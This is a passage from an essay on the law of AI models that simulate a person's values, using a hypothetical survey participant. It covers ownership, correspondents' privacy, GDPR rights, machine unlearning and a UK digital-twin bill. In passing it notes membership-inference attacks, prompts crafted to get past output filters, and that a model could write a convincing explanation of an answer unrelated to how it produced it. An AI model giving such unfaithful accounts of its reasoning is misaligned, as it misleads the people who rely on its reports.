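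The preprint by Jurcys and colleagues doesn't address the sale of a twin out of need, but it makes points that could be used in a reply. They accept that some things, such as slaves, should not be property because owning them offends public policy. They compare a twin to an arm or a face, which nobody may sell. They also insist that an owner must keep continuous control, so a permanent sale would be inconsistent with ownership as they define it. Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026), in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, add that replicas affect people's dignity and autonomy as well as their economic interests.

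These points support a rule under which Nuala could license her model for a limited time but never sell it. That would answer Solove fairly well, although companies would pay less for a licence she could end. It would also conflict with the right to transfer that Fenwick and Jurcys give the owner. The more limits lawmakers add to protect her, the closer her ownership comes to the enforceable rights that Bonagiri and colleagues prefer to ownership. In *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Popp describes a related worry that the law professor Jennifer Rothman has about rights in a person's likeness.

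### The developer's contribution

Nuala did not write the language model or the software around it, and a developer could reasonably claim a share of anything that depends on them. Jurcys and colleagues reply that technology changes while the data stays, so the language model and software become less relevant to ownership over time. The strength of this reply depends on how the builder made the model of her values.

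The reply is strong if the builder pasted a transcript into a prompt. Park and colleagues moved the same transcripts from one company's language model to another's. Nuala could likewise take her transcript to a new provider without claiming any right to a company's model weights.

Training makes the two contributions harder to separate. Second Me trains a small open model, so its user could take the whole trained model away. A company that had trained its own closed model on Nuala's data would have to either hand over weights it had spent heavily to produce or keep a model of her. Even a separate bundle of the kind Schneider and colleagues designed normally works only with the model it was trained for. And if other participants' interviews had also shaped the weights, giving them to Nuala would give her traces of those participants' data.

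Roman jurists, whose tests Jurcys and colleagues invoke, debated who owns the wine when one person makes it from another's grapes. The emperor Justinian's compromise gave the new thing to the owner of the materials if it could be turned back into them, and otherwise to the maker. By that rule, Nuala would own a prompted model, which can be separated into a transcript and an unchanged language model, and the company would own a model it had trained on her data. Modern courts don't have to follow Justinian, but his rule shows that the owner of the materials doesn't always own what is made from them.

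Jurcys and colleagues also want a guarantee that the provider can't cut the link between a person and her twin. Taken literally, this would require companies to run old models indefinitely. Wellyanto and colleagues can no longer run their own system, partly because the version of Gemini it used is obsolete. Requiring companies to warn users and return their data in a usable form would be more realistic, and would serve most of the purpose of portability.

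### When the data is about several people

The hardest problem for ownership is that much of a person's data is also about other people. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog that opposes property rights in data, asks how lawmakers would assign rights in group messages, photos and genetic information, and whether each person could sell jointly held data.

The closest Jurcys and colleagues come to an answer is that a person owns only the copy in her own enclave. That determines who owns each file, but not whether Nuala may let a company question a model that draws on her brother's arrest. The law divides the rights in a similar conflict over letters. The recipient owns the paper, but the writer usually keeps the copyright, so the recipient may keep or sell the letter but may not publish it.

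Jurcys and colleagues also use an economic argument for single ownership. A sole owner gets all the benefit from a resource and bears all the losses, so she has good reason to manage it well. But Nuala doesn't bear all the losses from her model. If one of its answers reveals Declan's arrest to his employer, he may lose his job, while she keeps her licence fee.

Joint ownership has problems of its own. If everyone in an archive had to agree, one person who could not be found would block the model. If any one of them could license it alone, the others would have no protection.

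### A ten-year message archive

A model of one person can involve many other people. Wellyanto, a researcher at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues built a model that imitated him in chats with his friends. He collected his messages for it from 4,637 conversations on six services. Facebook Messenger supplied nearly two-thirds of the messages. The dating apps Tinder and Hinge supplied more than a quarter of the conversations but only about 1% of the messages.

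Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, and the longest had 10,004. So most of his 2,949 correspondents appear only briefly, but a few probably wrote enough for someone to build a model of them too.

It would be hard to separate his part of the archive from that of the people he talked to, because the system used their messages as context for his. How he comes across also depends on whom he is talking to. Early versions that drew only on WhatsApp, where he talked to his family, were polite and reserved, while a version that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirty.

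Only Wellyanto looked at those messages, and the raw text never left his device. He filtered out sensitive conversations by hand, removed links, pictures and videos, replaced each sender's name with a code and then deleted the list that matched codes to names. Only the processed messages went to Google's servers, under terms that barred Google from using them to improve its products. The team did not try to learn anything about the correspondents. During the experiment, a facilitator watched each chat and could stop it if the system revealed someone else's information, which never happened.

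These safeguards are better than most users could manage, but they relied heavily on one person's judgement. Wellyanto decided what counted as sensitive, rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died. His correspondents had no part in that decision. Withholding names from the system may also leave it unable to recall useful facts. A commercial service with millions of users couldn't have a person watching every conversation, and Wellyanto and colleagues accept that it would need reliable automatic controls.

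### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

The Apple Messages plugin that OpenAI announced on 20 August 2026 makes such archives much easier to search. It gives an AI system access to material that could be used to build a personal value model, including messages from people who have never used ChatGPT, though the plugin does not build such a model itself.

The user has to install the plugin and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and doesn't upload or index the whole history. The company also says the resulting chats stay on the user's computer by default. If she chooses to store a chat in the cloud, any messages in it go there too, and ChatGPT may use them in what it remembers about her.

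Local storage is a real limit, but OpenAI can still handle the text. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out that the company processes a conversation whenever someone uses ChatGPT.

The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that the people he messaged would "never be notified" if he installed the plugin, and compared it to spyware. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* adds that one member of a group chat can expose the whole thread. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was "a little too strong", because the user has to turn the feature on, but he still saw a significant risk. His defence applies only to the user, because her friends did not give permission.

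The Freedom of the Press Foundation also makes the best case that this problem is not new. People who send private messages have always had to trust the recipient, who could take a screenshot and store it anywhere. But a screenshot takes effort and usually captures one exchange. A friend who means no harm can ask ChatGPT what Nuala has said about her health over ten years and get an answer in seconds.

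### The setting in which people spoke

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that every setting has norms about what people may reveal and where the information may go next. A patient tells her doctor about a drinking problem and expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer. In Nissenbaum's view, privacy is violated when information moves against the norms under which someone shared it, even if nobody stole it and it was never strictly secret.

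Wellyanto and colleagues apply this to messages. People who write to a friend in a private channel have not agreed to have the text sent to a service with different rules on storage, training and legal access. Some settings have especially strict norms. In *Is AI reading your attorney client text message*, the law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters and to treat AI with access to messages as something their firms must govern.

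Declan told his sister about his arrest because she was his sister. She may not have broken any norm by telling a university interviewer, since people cannot tell their life stories without mentioning their families. Using the interview to answer an insurance advertiser's questions is much further removed from a conversation between brother and sister. Ownership cannot capture this difference well, because the transcript has the same owner in both settings, yet its use can be acceptable in one and a betrayal in the other.

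Contextual integrity is less helpful when a practice is too new to have settled norms. People haven't yet agreed whether a friend may run an old conversation through an AI system, and companies can shape the norm by releasing the product first. Some defenders of ownership, including Jurcys, Porsdam Mann and Earp, have also endorsed a broader approach. They contributed to *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026), a consensus paper that bases its framework on harm and proportionality and lets the weight of other values vary by setting. Under such a framework, harm to Declan can count directly, whether or not he owns anything.

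### The limits of the household exemption

The EU's GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Wellyanto and colleagues explain that this exemption puts a person's use of her own correspondence outside the Regulation but doesn't give her permission to use it. Other laws, such as those on confidentiality, may still apply. They also think the exemption is unlikely to cover a research project like theirs.

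The GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities is narrower than many people would expect. In 2003 the European Court of Justice refused the same exemption, under an earlier law, to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her parish colleagues on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read it. The exemption also covers only the individual. The GDPR's preamble states that the Regulation still applies to companies that provide the means of processing data for personal use.

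Nuala can rely on the exemption for purely personal activity while she keeps a model of herself at home, but not once she licenses it to companies for a fee. She may then become a controller with legal duties to her brother, Declan. This is a difficulty for the ownership view, because profiting from her ownership could give Declan rights against her that he did not have before.

### What a correspondent could be offered

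Wellyanto and colleagues would put consent controls in the messaging platform, because it can reach both sides of a conversation. Apple, for example, could tell Nuala that a friend had connected their messages to an AI service, and let her refuse for that conversation and change her mind later. At present OpenAI's plugin reads the copy on the friend's Mac using existing permissions, so a refusal would have no effect unless Apple enforced it there. Apple also may not be neutral, since in August it was planning a similar feature for its own assistant, Siri.

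Notice alone may not achieve much. An article in The Jerusalem Post asks whether a disclosure at the start of a thread would help someone who is mid-conversation with a friend. It would at least let her move a sensitive subject to a phone call. Notice comes too late for old messages, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that asking for agreement can't work when people have lost touch or died. They leave open whether access should require each correspondent's agreement or continue until someone objects.

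A reasonable compromise would treat old and new messages differently. For new ones, the platform could give notice and honour refusals. For old ones, a builder could use only what the represented person wrote, unless the correspondent agreed to more. Dating app exports already contain only the user's own messages. The model would lose context, since "I completely agree" means little without the message before it. But the builder could ask the few dozen people who wrote most for permission to include their messages, instead of tracing thousands of near-strangers.

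Interviews need a different arrangement, because no platform connects Nuala's interviewer to her brother Declan. If the university wrote to him, the letter would reveal that she had talked about him. A similar letter to a violent former husband could endanger the interviewee who had described him. The university could instead ask Nuala at the end of the interview which passages concern other people's secrets, and offer to remove them.

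If Declan found out anyway and objected, the university could delete the story of his arrest, or keep it and block questions about him. Deletion would protect him better, since a blocked story can still appear in answers to other questions, but it would reduce the model's accuracy more.

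## The case for legal rights over the data instead of ownership

Declan has no contract with the university and owns nothing in its files, but EU law still gives him rights against it. The transcript contains personal data about him, so he can ask what the university holds, object to the use of that data and ask for it to be deleted. The university also needs specific legal authority to keep the story of his arrest, because the GDPR restricts data about criminal offences. Nuala has similar rights, no matter who holds the model or what anyone paid for it.

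Bonagiri and colleagues would build on rights like these instead of letting either the represented person or the company own the model. They argue for this mostly through invented cases, and they don't answer Jurcys and colleagues' complaint that big companies keep personal data by default. But one of the cases is a good example of what ownership would not cover.

A mental health clinic builds a model of Diego, a patient, from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use, and tests treatments on the model before trying them on him. The model predicts that involving his family would help, but Diego says it would hurt. Even if he owned the model, his therapist could still believe it over him. He would also have no property claim to a persona of "patients like Diego" that the clinic applied to him. A right to contest what others claim about him would cover both situations.

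Rights are also harder to sell than property. Under the GDPR a person can withdraw consent at any time and can't sign away that right in a contract. A company that paid Nuala €5,000 for permanent use of her model would still need her explicit consent to process data about her politics and her illness, and she could withdraw that consent even at 65.

### The five axes

Bonagiri and colleagues compare models of people on five axes, including authority and autonomy. Authority is what the model may do on the person's behalf. In another of their cases, a designer named Maya has a model of her that drafts her emails, and it should need separate permission before it commits her to a contract. Autonomy is whether the model waits for instructions or acts on its own, for example by running simulations without the person's knowledge.

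Nuala's model scores low on both, since it sends no messages and answers only when asked. Diego's model also scores low on both, but his clinicians change his treatment because of it. Rules written for AI agents focus on what a system can do in the outside world, so they would miss a model like Diego's, which influences what people do.

Access and control covers who may inspect, correct, export, suspend or retire the model, and who may see its answers. Accountability covers who is responsible for harm. If Diego's treatment goes wrong, the vendor can point out that a human therapist made the decision, and the therapist can blame the vendor's prediction. Availability covers who gets the benefits and who can refuse a model without losing work, education or care. It also includes limits on institutions that run thousands of proxies at once, for example to negotiate or lobby.

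Under this scheme, a system is high-risk if it works in a field such as healthcare, employment or political persuasion, if an institution uses it to model somebody else, or if the person being modeled hasn't meaningfully consented, among other triggers. Almost any value model that an outsider consults would qualify, including one that a company consults about the price of shampoo. The category is very broad, although the independent review called for is proportionate to the risk.

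Operators of high-risk systems would have to get separate permission for collecting data, modelling the person, simulating her reactions, intervening in her life, acting in her name, sharing with third parties and later reuse. They would test whether the model measures what it is meant to measure, since a system may correctly predict missed appointments but attribute them to low motivation when the patient has no reliable transport. Operators would also keep logs, label anything a proxy writes, give people a way to dispute its claims, and retire outdated models.

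None of this is law yet. Much of it extends the GDPR, which already gives Nuala a good deal.

### Whether the university may build the model

A controller needs a lawful basis before it processes personal data. An Irish university would probably rely on consent or on its public-interest task of doing research, and a company might claim a legitimate interest. The basis it chooses affects what Nuala can demand later.

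| Lawful basis | If Nuala wants the processing to stop | Right to move her data elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She withdraws consent, and the controller must stop | Yes |
| Public-interest task | She objects, but the controller may continue if it has compelling grounds or the research is necessary for a public-interest task | No |
| Legitimate interest | She objects, but the controller may continue if it has compelling grounds | No |

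She can't tell which of these applies from having signed a consent form, because ethics committees require one even when the university's legal basis is its public-interest task. She has to look in the privacy notice.

Nuala's religion, politics, union work and illness are special category data, so using them requires an exception as well as a lawful basis. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers scientific research under EU or national law, with suitable safeguards. The insurance advertiser would struggle to describe its test as research, and legitimate interest is not an exception, so the advertiser would need Nuala's explicit consent.

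The principle of purpose limitation bars a controller from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The GDPR presumes that later scientific research is compatible, so another university could probably study whether the model predicts Nuala's views on housing. That presumption doesn't cover the advertiser. The principle is hard to enforce, however, because the same transcript and software can be used to answer the university's questions and the advertiser's. Bonagiri and colleagues would therefore support it with data tags, access controls, contracts and logs that make a change of use visible.

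The research provisions also let EU countries limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection where exercising them would seriously impair research, and Irish law does so. The right to erasure has its own research exception. A participant in an academic study can therefore have weaker legal rights than a company's customer. This is reasonable while the university keeps the models in-house and publishes averages, but it is much harder to defend once outsiders can put questions to one person's model.

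The university must assess the impact of any processing likely to create a high risk before that processing starts. The GDPR lists large-scale use of special category data as an example, and a thousand life stories would probably count. For a value model, the assessment should cover which questions the operator will block, whether anyone will see answers for individuals, and what happens when a stronger language model becomes available. If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, the university must consult the regulator before going ahead.

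### What Nuala can ask for

Nuala can ask for a copy of her transcript, her questionnaires and the answers the model has given about her, at least where those answers count as her personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people are normally entitled to the names of those who received their data. So even if the privacy notice mentioned only "research partners", she could find out that the insurance advertiser received hers. To find out how the model would answer a question nobody has asked it yet, she would have to question it herself, and the GDPR doesn't clearly let her.

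Correction is more difficult. Suppose the model answers that Nuala opposes assisted dying, when she supports it. The university could reply that its file accurately records what the model predicted. In a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A study of prediction errors needs to keep the errors, so it would be enough to put her real answer beside the prediction. But if the operator gives the prediction to someone who will take it for her opinion, it is inaccurate for that purpose and the operator should replace it.

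How to correct the model itself depends on how it was built. If the model is prompted with a transcript, the operator can add a line stating the person's actual view, which should also help with related questions. The operator could instead correct only the answer to that one question, but the old answer might return when the question is reworded. A model with trained weights has no sentence to change, so the builder would have to retrain it.

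To correct a wrong guess, Nuala also has to tell the operator what she thinks, which she may have wanted to keep private. She might do better to have the operator stop predicting her views on the subject. The dispute procedure that Bonagiri and colleagues propose would allow this. A person could object that the model doesn't represent her, that it is out of date or that an inference is harmful, without having to prove in technical terms that it was false. Her word should settle what she thinks now, but it is weaker evidence about what she will do, since people often predict their own behaviour badly.

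The GDPR lets a person who disputes the accuracy of her data restrict its use while the dispute lasts. The controller may still store the data but can do little else with it. This may be the most useful right for someone whose values have been modeled, because it lets her pause use of the model before anyone has settled whether it is accurate.

Nuala's right to move her data covers what she "provided". European regulators count data a service observes about its user as provided, but not data it infers. Her transcript and questionnaire answers would qualify if the university relied on consent. A prompted model consists almost entirely of the transcript, so this right gives her much of the portability that Jurcys and colleagues wanted from ownership. A company that had trained weights on her data would have to give her the data but could keep the weights, unless she also had a right to have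 them erased.

Nuala's right to object is absolute only for direct marketing. An insurer that used the model to choose which advertisement to send her would have to stop when she objected. If it used her model to test an advertisement meant for other people, it would not be marketing to her, and she would have to withdraw her consent to stop it.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Most research on value models involves no such decision. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could be making an automated decision by producing a credit score, if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the operator of Nuala's model might be making a decision about her if an insurer based her premium largely on the model's answers.

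### Erasing a person from each kind of model

If Nuala withdraws her consent and the university has no other legal ground for keeping her data, the university must erase the data, subject to the research exception. For a prompted model, it should delete the stored predictions along with the transcript, because someone could paste a few hundred of the predictions into a new prompt and build a rougher model of her.

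Deleting personal data takes longer when a model searches an archive. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on this. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026), they would have organisations find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of a system's memory, including caches and indexes arranged by meaning.

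If the builder trained weights on Nuala's data alone, those weights are usually stored in an adapter, a small file of extra weights like the bundles that Schneider and colleagues designed. The university can delete the adapter along with the records used to train it.

An adapter trained on a thousand people still holds traces of Nuala after the university deletes her transcript, and the reliable remedy is to retrain it without her. Retraining is daunting for the maker of a large language model, but much less so for an adapter like this one. The interviews that Park and colleagues collected total about 6.8 million words, which is a small training job by current standards. An operator that says removing those traces is technically impossible should have to explain why it can't repeat training it has already done.

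Operators can plan ahead to reduce the retraining that each erasure request requires. In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into separate groups, training a model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 groups of 50 people, one erasure request means retraining on 49 people instead of 999. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate, since 20 requests from random people would require retraining about 13 of the 20 models. Each model also learns from fewer people, which may make it less accurate.

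An operator could instead filter the output so that nothing about Nuala appears. This may be useful while she waits, but it isn't erasure. Barberá and Popa-Fabre's *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), the expert report that accompanies the Council of Europe's guidelines, calls filtering "ineffective at preventing training data leakage" (quoted in PPC Land). An attacker can design prompts that get round the filter.

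### Whether trained weights can forget one person

Researchers check for traces of training data with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a model learned from a particular text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under strict tests, earlier attacks did no better than guessing on the vast collections used for a language model's initial training. They did much better on models trained further on a small dataset, because developers often go through such data several times and each example has more influence on the model. An adapter built from a thousand interviews is much closer to the second case, so Nuala has more reason to worry about it than about a blog post she once wrote.

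Newer attacks also combine weak signals from many sentences, and a two-hour interview contains many. Repetition adds to the risk. According to PPC Land, Barberá and Popa-Fabre cite research in which a model reproduced a passage about 1,000 times more often if it appeared ten times in the training data than if it appeared once. A builder who turns Nuala's life into hundreds of practice questions will repeat the same facts many times. Du and colleagues report that training a common kind of adapter leaks less than retraining all the weights, though stronger attacks may reduce that advantage.

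Developers would like to remove one person's data from a model without retraining it, a process researchers call machine unlearning. Most methods adjust the weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers. In 2024 Maini and colleagues built a benchmark, TOFU, that closely resembles Nuala's case. They trained language models on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them, as few as two. None of the methods they tested left a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on those authors.

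Some of the apparent forgetting is also easily undone. Zhang and colleagues found that same year that models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average after unlearning. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. An operator who tells Nuala that a model has unlearned her data should therefore say what tests it passed. Even if it did well, a better attack might still recover the information.

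Differential privacy limits each person's influence during training instead of removing it afterwards. Let *M* be a training procedure that adds random noise, and let *D* and *D′* be the same dataset with and without Nuala. The procedure must satisfy the following for every set *S* of possible results, and also with *D* and *D′* exchanged:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, including Nuala's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which is a weak guarantee. The builder must also treat everything she supplied as one unit, because a guarantee that covers a single training example gives much less protection to a person who supplied hundreds.

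Du and colleagues warn that training with differential privacy can make a model less useful. That loss may be acceptable for a shared adapter, which is meant to learn how interviews relate to answers in general. Strong differential privacy would defeat the purpose of weights meant to imitate Nuala, because they have to depend on her data. In that case, a separate adapter that the operator can delete protects her better.

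### Opinion 28/2024 and what followed

This matters legally only if a model's weights can contain personal data, and Europe's regulators disagreed about that. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights could apply to its inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

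The Board said that AI models are not always anonymous, so regulators must decide case by case whether one is. A model falls outside the GDPR only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. The Board also said that a developer relying on legitimate interest must name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. A survey panel member who answered questions in 2015 could hardly have expected that a model would answer new ones for her.

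The Board then considered models built unlawfully. A regulator can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the developer to delete part of the dataset or even the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it. If the university had no valid consent, the insurance advertiser could not ignore the problem just because it became involved after the model was built.

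But the Board expressly left out special category data, automated decisions, compatible purposes and impact assessments, which are among the most important issues for a value model. Its later work focuses on language models in general. The Board's expert report *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025) traces personal data through different kinds of language model service. The law firm Morais Leitão notes that the report isn't binding and that it stresses the need for impact assessments.

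In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a lawful basis for processing personal data. That same year, Ireland's data protection authority did not stop Meta from training AI on European users' public posts, after Meta made its objection form easier to use.

In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on collecting personal data from websites to train generative AI, as Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* (2026) explains. The guidelines matter for anyone who wants to build a value model from a stranger's public posts. PPC Land reports that they require developers who rely on legitimate interest to pass a three-part test.

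### State law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but around twenty states have passed broad privacy laws. Most let residents see, correct, delete and move their data, and opt out of profiling used in important decisions. Minnesota also lets people question the result of such profiling and have the decision reconsidered if the data was wrong. Since 2025, California's law has recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, a description that fits a value model well.

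These laws mainly cover businesses above a certain size, and many exempt universities, so the Stanford participants depend on their consent terms. A Californian's right to deletion covers information a business collected from her, which may exclude information it bought elsewhere. In most cases she can't sue, so enforcement depends on state officials. Federal regulators have sometimes gone further. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

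### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) come closer to addressing value models than the EDPB's opinion does. The May draft cites the Stanford simulations as evidence that language models can reproduce how individuals answer surveys. It also warns of "predictive data-caging", in which a system keeps predicting and nudging a person until her past data constrains what she encounters next.

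The drafters treat a false statement about an identifiable person as potentially that person's personal data, even if a model made it up. They apply the duty of accuracy to a model's outputs as well as its dataset. Under this reading, Nuala could challenge the assisted dying prediction without first finding an error in her transcript. The drafters also acknowledge that it can be hard to determine who must erase data contained in a model's weights.

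A later version, dated 26 August, recommends that operators switch off persistent memory by default unless they need it for a specified purpose. PPC Land also reports a warning against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it processed data. That warning would apply to a value model's explanations of its answers. If Nuala asked why it predicted that she opposed assisted dying, it could write a convincing paragraph about her religious upbringing that had little to do with how it produced the answer.

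In *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons calls the May draft a "structured warning" to controllers. It is only a warning because the guidelines interpret an existing treaty, Convention 108, and create no new rights. They rely on a modernised version of the treaty that is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026), that version had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs by June.

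The committee in charge discussed the guidelines that month without adopting them and asked for written comments. It planned to discuss them again at its September and mid-November meetings. PPC Land notes that the September agenda did not commit the committee to an adoption date, and the August text was still a draft.

### Rights that people seldom use

Few people use the rights they already have. In a 2019 survey for the European Commission, 18% of respondents said they had ever used the right to see the data that any company or public body held about them, and 13% said they had used the right to have it deleted. Nuala would have to remember the study, find the right office, write a request and understand the answer, and she would notice little benefit.

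Ownership has the same problem, since an owner also has to find out who is using her model and take them to court. Defenders of the rights approach can add that much of data protection law works without a request. The university must limit its purposes, assess the risks and secure the data regardless. The GDPR also lets non-profit groups bring complaints on people's behalf. California has cut the effort further with a public website that sends one request to every registered data broker, and brokers had to start acting on those requests in August 2026. If operators of value models had to register, a similar service would let Nuala withdraw from all the models at once.

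Someone still has to enforce these duties, and regulators can inspect only a fraction of controllers. A low number of requests is also hard to interpret, because participants may be content or may have forgotten that the model exists. Operators could find out which by sending participants a yearly summary of how others have used their models, with a simple way to pause the models.

### Harm before any decision

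A more serious criticism of existing law, from Bonagiri and colleagues, is that its strongest protections arrive too late. Diego's therapist may start to see him as a patient who doesn't follow treatment because the model predicts that he won't. She speaks to him more cautiously, he trusts her less, and he drops out as predicted. If he disagrees with the model, she may treat that as a symptom. All of this can happen without a formal decision that he could appeal.

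The same could happen to Nuala at work. Suppose her employer buys access to her model and uses it to predict how she copes with stress. Her manager, meaning well, stops offering her the difficult night shifts that lead to promotion. Rules on automated decisions would probably not apply, because a human manager chose the rota and might never mention the model.

The GDPR offers some protection here beyond its rules on automated decisions. The employer would need a lawful basis even to ask the question, and an exception for any health data, and would have to tell Nuala what it was doing. Regulators rarely accept consent in the workplace because employees can't easily refuse their boss. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the rules on automated decisions may also cover some predictions when people rely on them heavily. But Nuala would find it hard to prove what her employer had done, because she sees only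 a rota.

Bonagiri and colleagues would therefore also give people a right to know when others model or simulate them, and would require records of when an institution relied on the output. Independent reviewers would examine high-risk simulations before they are run, even if the company doesn't call them research. Accuracy alone would not excuse an operator, because a manipulator can do more with an accurate model of someone's weaknesses than with a poor one.

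These additions would answer much of the criticism, but they could burden participants with notices. A study that put 50 questions to 1,000 models would produce 50,000 simulated answers, and no participant would want a separate notice for each of her 50. Periodic summaries would be enough when researchers only compute averages. Individual notice would be needed only when someone looks at one person's answers to decide how to deal with her.

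Even this depends on the operator keeping honest records. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person that somebody builds without her knowledge or meaningful consent, for instance from purchased data, workplace monitoring or her online posts. Nuala can't ask for access to a model she has never heard of, and its operator has good reason not to tell her about it.

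## The case for banning replicas made without permission

A ban would deal with shadow twins by making the builder responsible for getting permission first. Anyone who built a model of Nuala without her permission would be breaking the law from the day it first ran, even if she never heard of it. Somebody would still have to find the model. But an engineer whose manager asked for one could refuse by pointing to a one-line rule, and an auditor who found one would only have to ask to see the permission.

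A ban would also give Nuala less to prove. If her employer used a model of her to plan the rota, under data protection law she would have to argue about whether her employer had a lawful basis and how heavily the manager relied on the prediction. Under a ban, she would only need to show that the model existed and that she had not agreed to it.

In a press release for her bill, Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, argues on moral grounds that nobody has the right to impersonate another person for gain, so impersonating someone's preferences for revenue or political ends should not be legal either. The second claim does not clearly follow from the first, because an impersonator deceives somebody or trades on the target's identity, while a program that only predicts what someone will buy may do neither.

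Her argument about power is stronger. A few platforms hold models of billions of people, which she compares to secret police files. Suppose an insurer tries fifty sales pitches on Nuala's model, then uses the most successful one on her. Nuala never sees the other forty-nine, and she has no model of the insurer to practise on. If the insurer had to ask her permission first, she would at least know it was testing pitches on a model of her.

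### What Onwurah proposed

The Bill would apply in the United Kingdom, so it would protect Nuala only if she lived there, for example across the border in Enniskillen. Onwurah provisionally defines a digital twin as an electronic representation of an individual, made to simulate human appearance or "cognitive performance", with characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, "values and/or preferences". A text-only model of Nuala's opinions easily fits this definition, because it simulates how she thinks and has her values, or an approximation of them. The definition doesn't require that anyone could mistake the model for her.

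The Bill would require explicit consent, a standard borrowed from Article 9 of the UK GDPR, for building any twin not covered by the exemptions. This would apply even if the builder used nothing more sensitive than shopping records. A company could no longer rely on its legitimate interest.

Onwurah is particularly worried about children, because a camera in the cot, a smart toy and a phone can record a child from birth. She compares this to a stranger with a clipboard who follows a child around and notes what she eats, watches and reads. Under the Bill, a child under 13 could not give consent. From 13, British children can already agree to an online service's use of their data, but below that age the service can ask a parent. Onwurah's outline leaves open whether a parent could consent to a twin on the child's behalf. If so, the maker of a smart toy would only need to ask the parent who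 bought it. A strict ban below 13 would protect children better, though it might stop a hospital from modelling how a sick child copes with treatment.

Teenagers of 13 and over could consent for themselves. A model built at 13 may be a poor guide to the same person at 30, and she may not want anyone to consult it. Renewable consent would help, but Onwurah doesn't mention it.

Her two examples of exemptions are educational research and people who have died. The first could remove much of the protection for survey participants. If "educational research" means research at universities, the Bill would have allowed the team that interviewed Nuala to build a model of her without asking her. The team would still have had to satisfy an ethics committee and data protection law, so the older rules would protect her more than the new ban.

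A ban on creation also applies only when a model is made. Once Nuala has agreed to one, the next dispute will be about who may question it and on what subjects. Data protection law covers some of this, because her consent has to be specific and she can withdraw it. The ban would therefore have to work alongside the rules on use.

### What happened to the Bill

Onwurah introduced her proposal as a Ten Minute Rule Bill. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* describes these bills as policy aims that MPs put into legislative language to get a ten-minute speaking slot. The slot comes just after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when the chamber and press gallery are fuller than usual. MPs use it to draw attention to a subject, and few of these bills become law. A bill may have only a title and a one-sentence summary when it is introduced, according to Parallel Parliament,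 a website that tracks legislation.

Westminster Brief's archive of her speeches, *Dame Chi Onwurah*, records that on 9 September 2026 she asked the Commons for leave to bring in the Bill. The House gave leave, and the Bill had its first reading. Its long title, given in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), is milder than her press release. The title refers to "regulation" of software that models a person's preferences or behaviour, and to provision about individuals' rights, but doesn't mention a ban. A bill with that title could end up creating rights close to those that Bonagiri and colleagues want.

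UK Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. The Commons sat that day, but the agenda in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) opened with four other private members' bills. Debate on these Fridays ends at 2.30 pm, and a bill that MPs haven't reached by then can advance only if nobody objects. A bill that passes second reading must still go through committee, two more stages in the Commons and all its stages in the House of Lords.

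Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, judged the Bill unlikely to become law without government support. The Bill matters mainly as a draft of what a government might adopt, and as a rare attempt to include values and preferences in a law about replicas.

### What existing replica laws cover

Onwurah cites France, Tennessee and Denmark as examples. Their measures, and the best-known American ones, mostly protect how a person looks and sounds.

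| Measure | What it protects | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| France, article 226-8 of the criminal code | A person's image or words, in pictures or sound | Sharing an AI imitation without consent, unless it is obviously or openly AI-generated |
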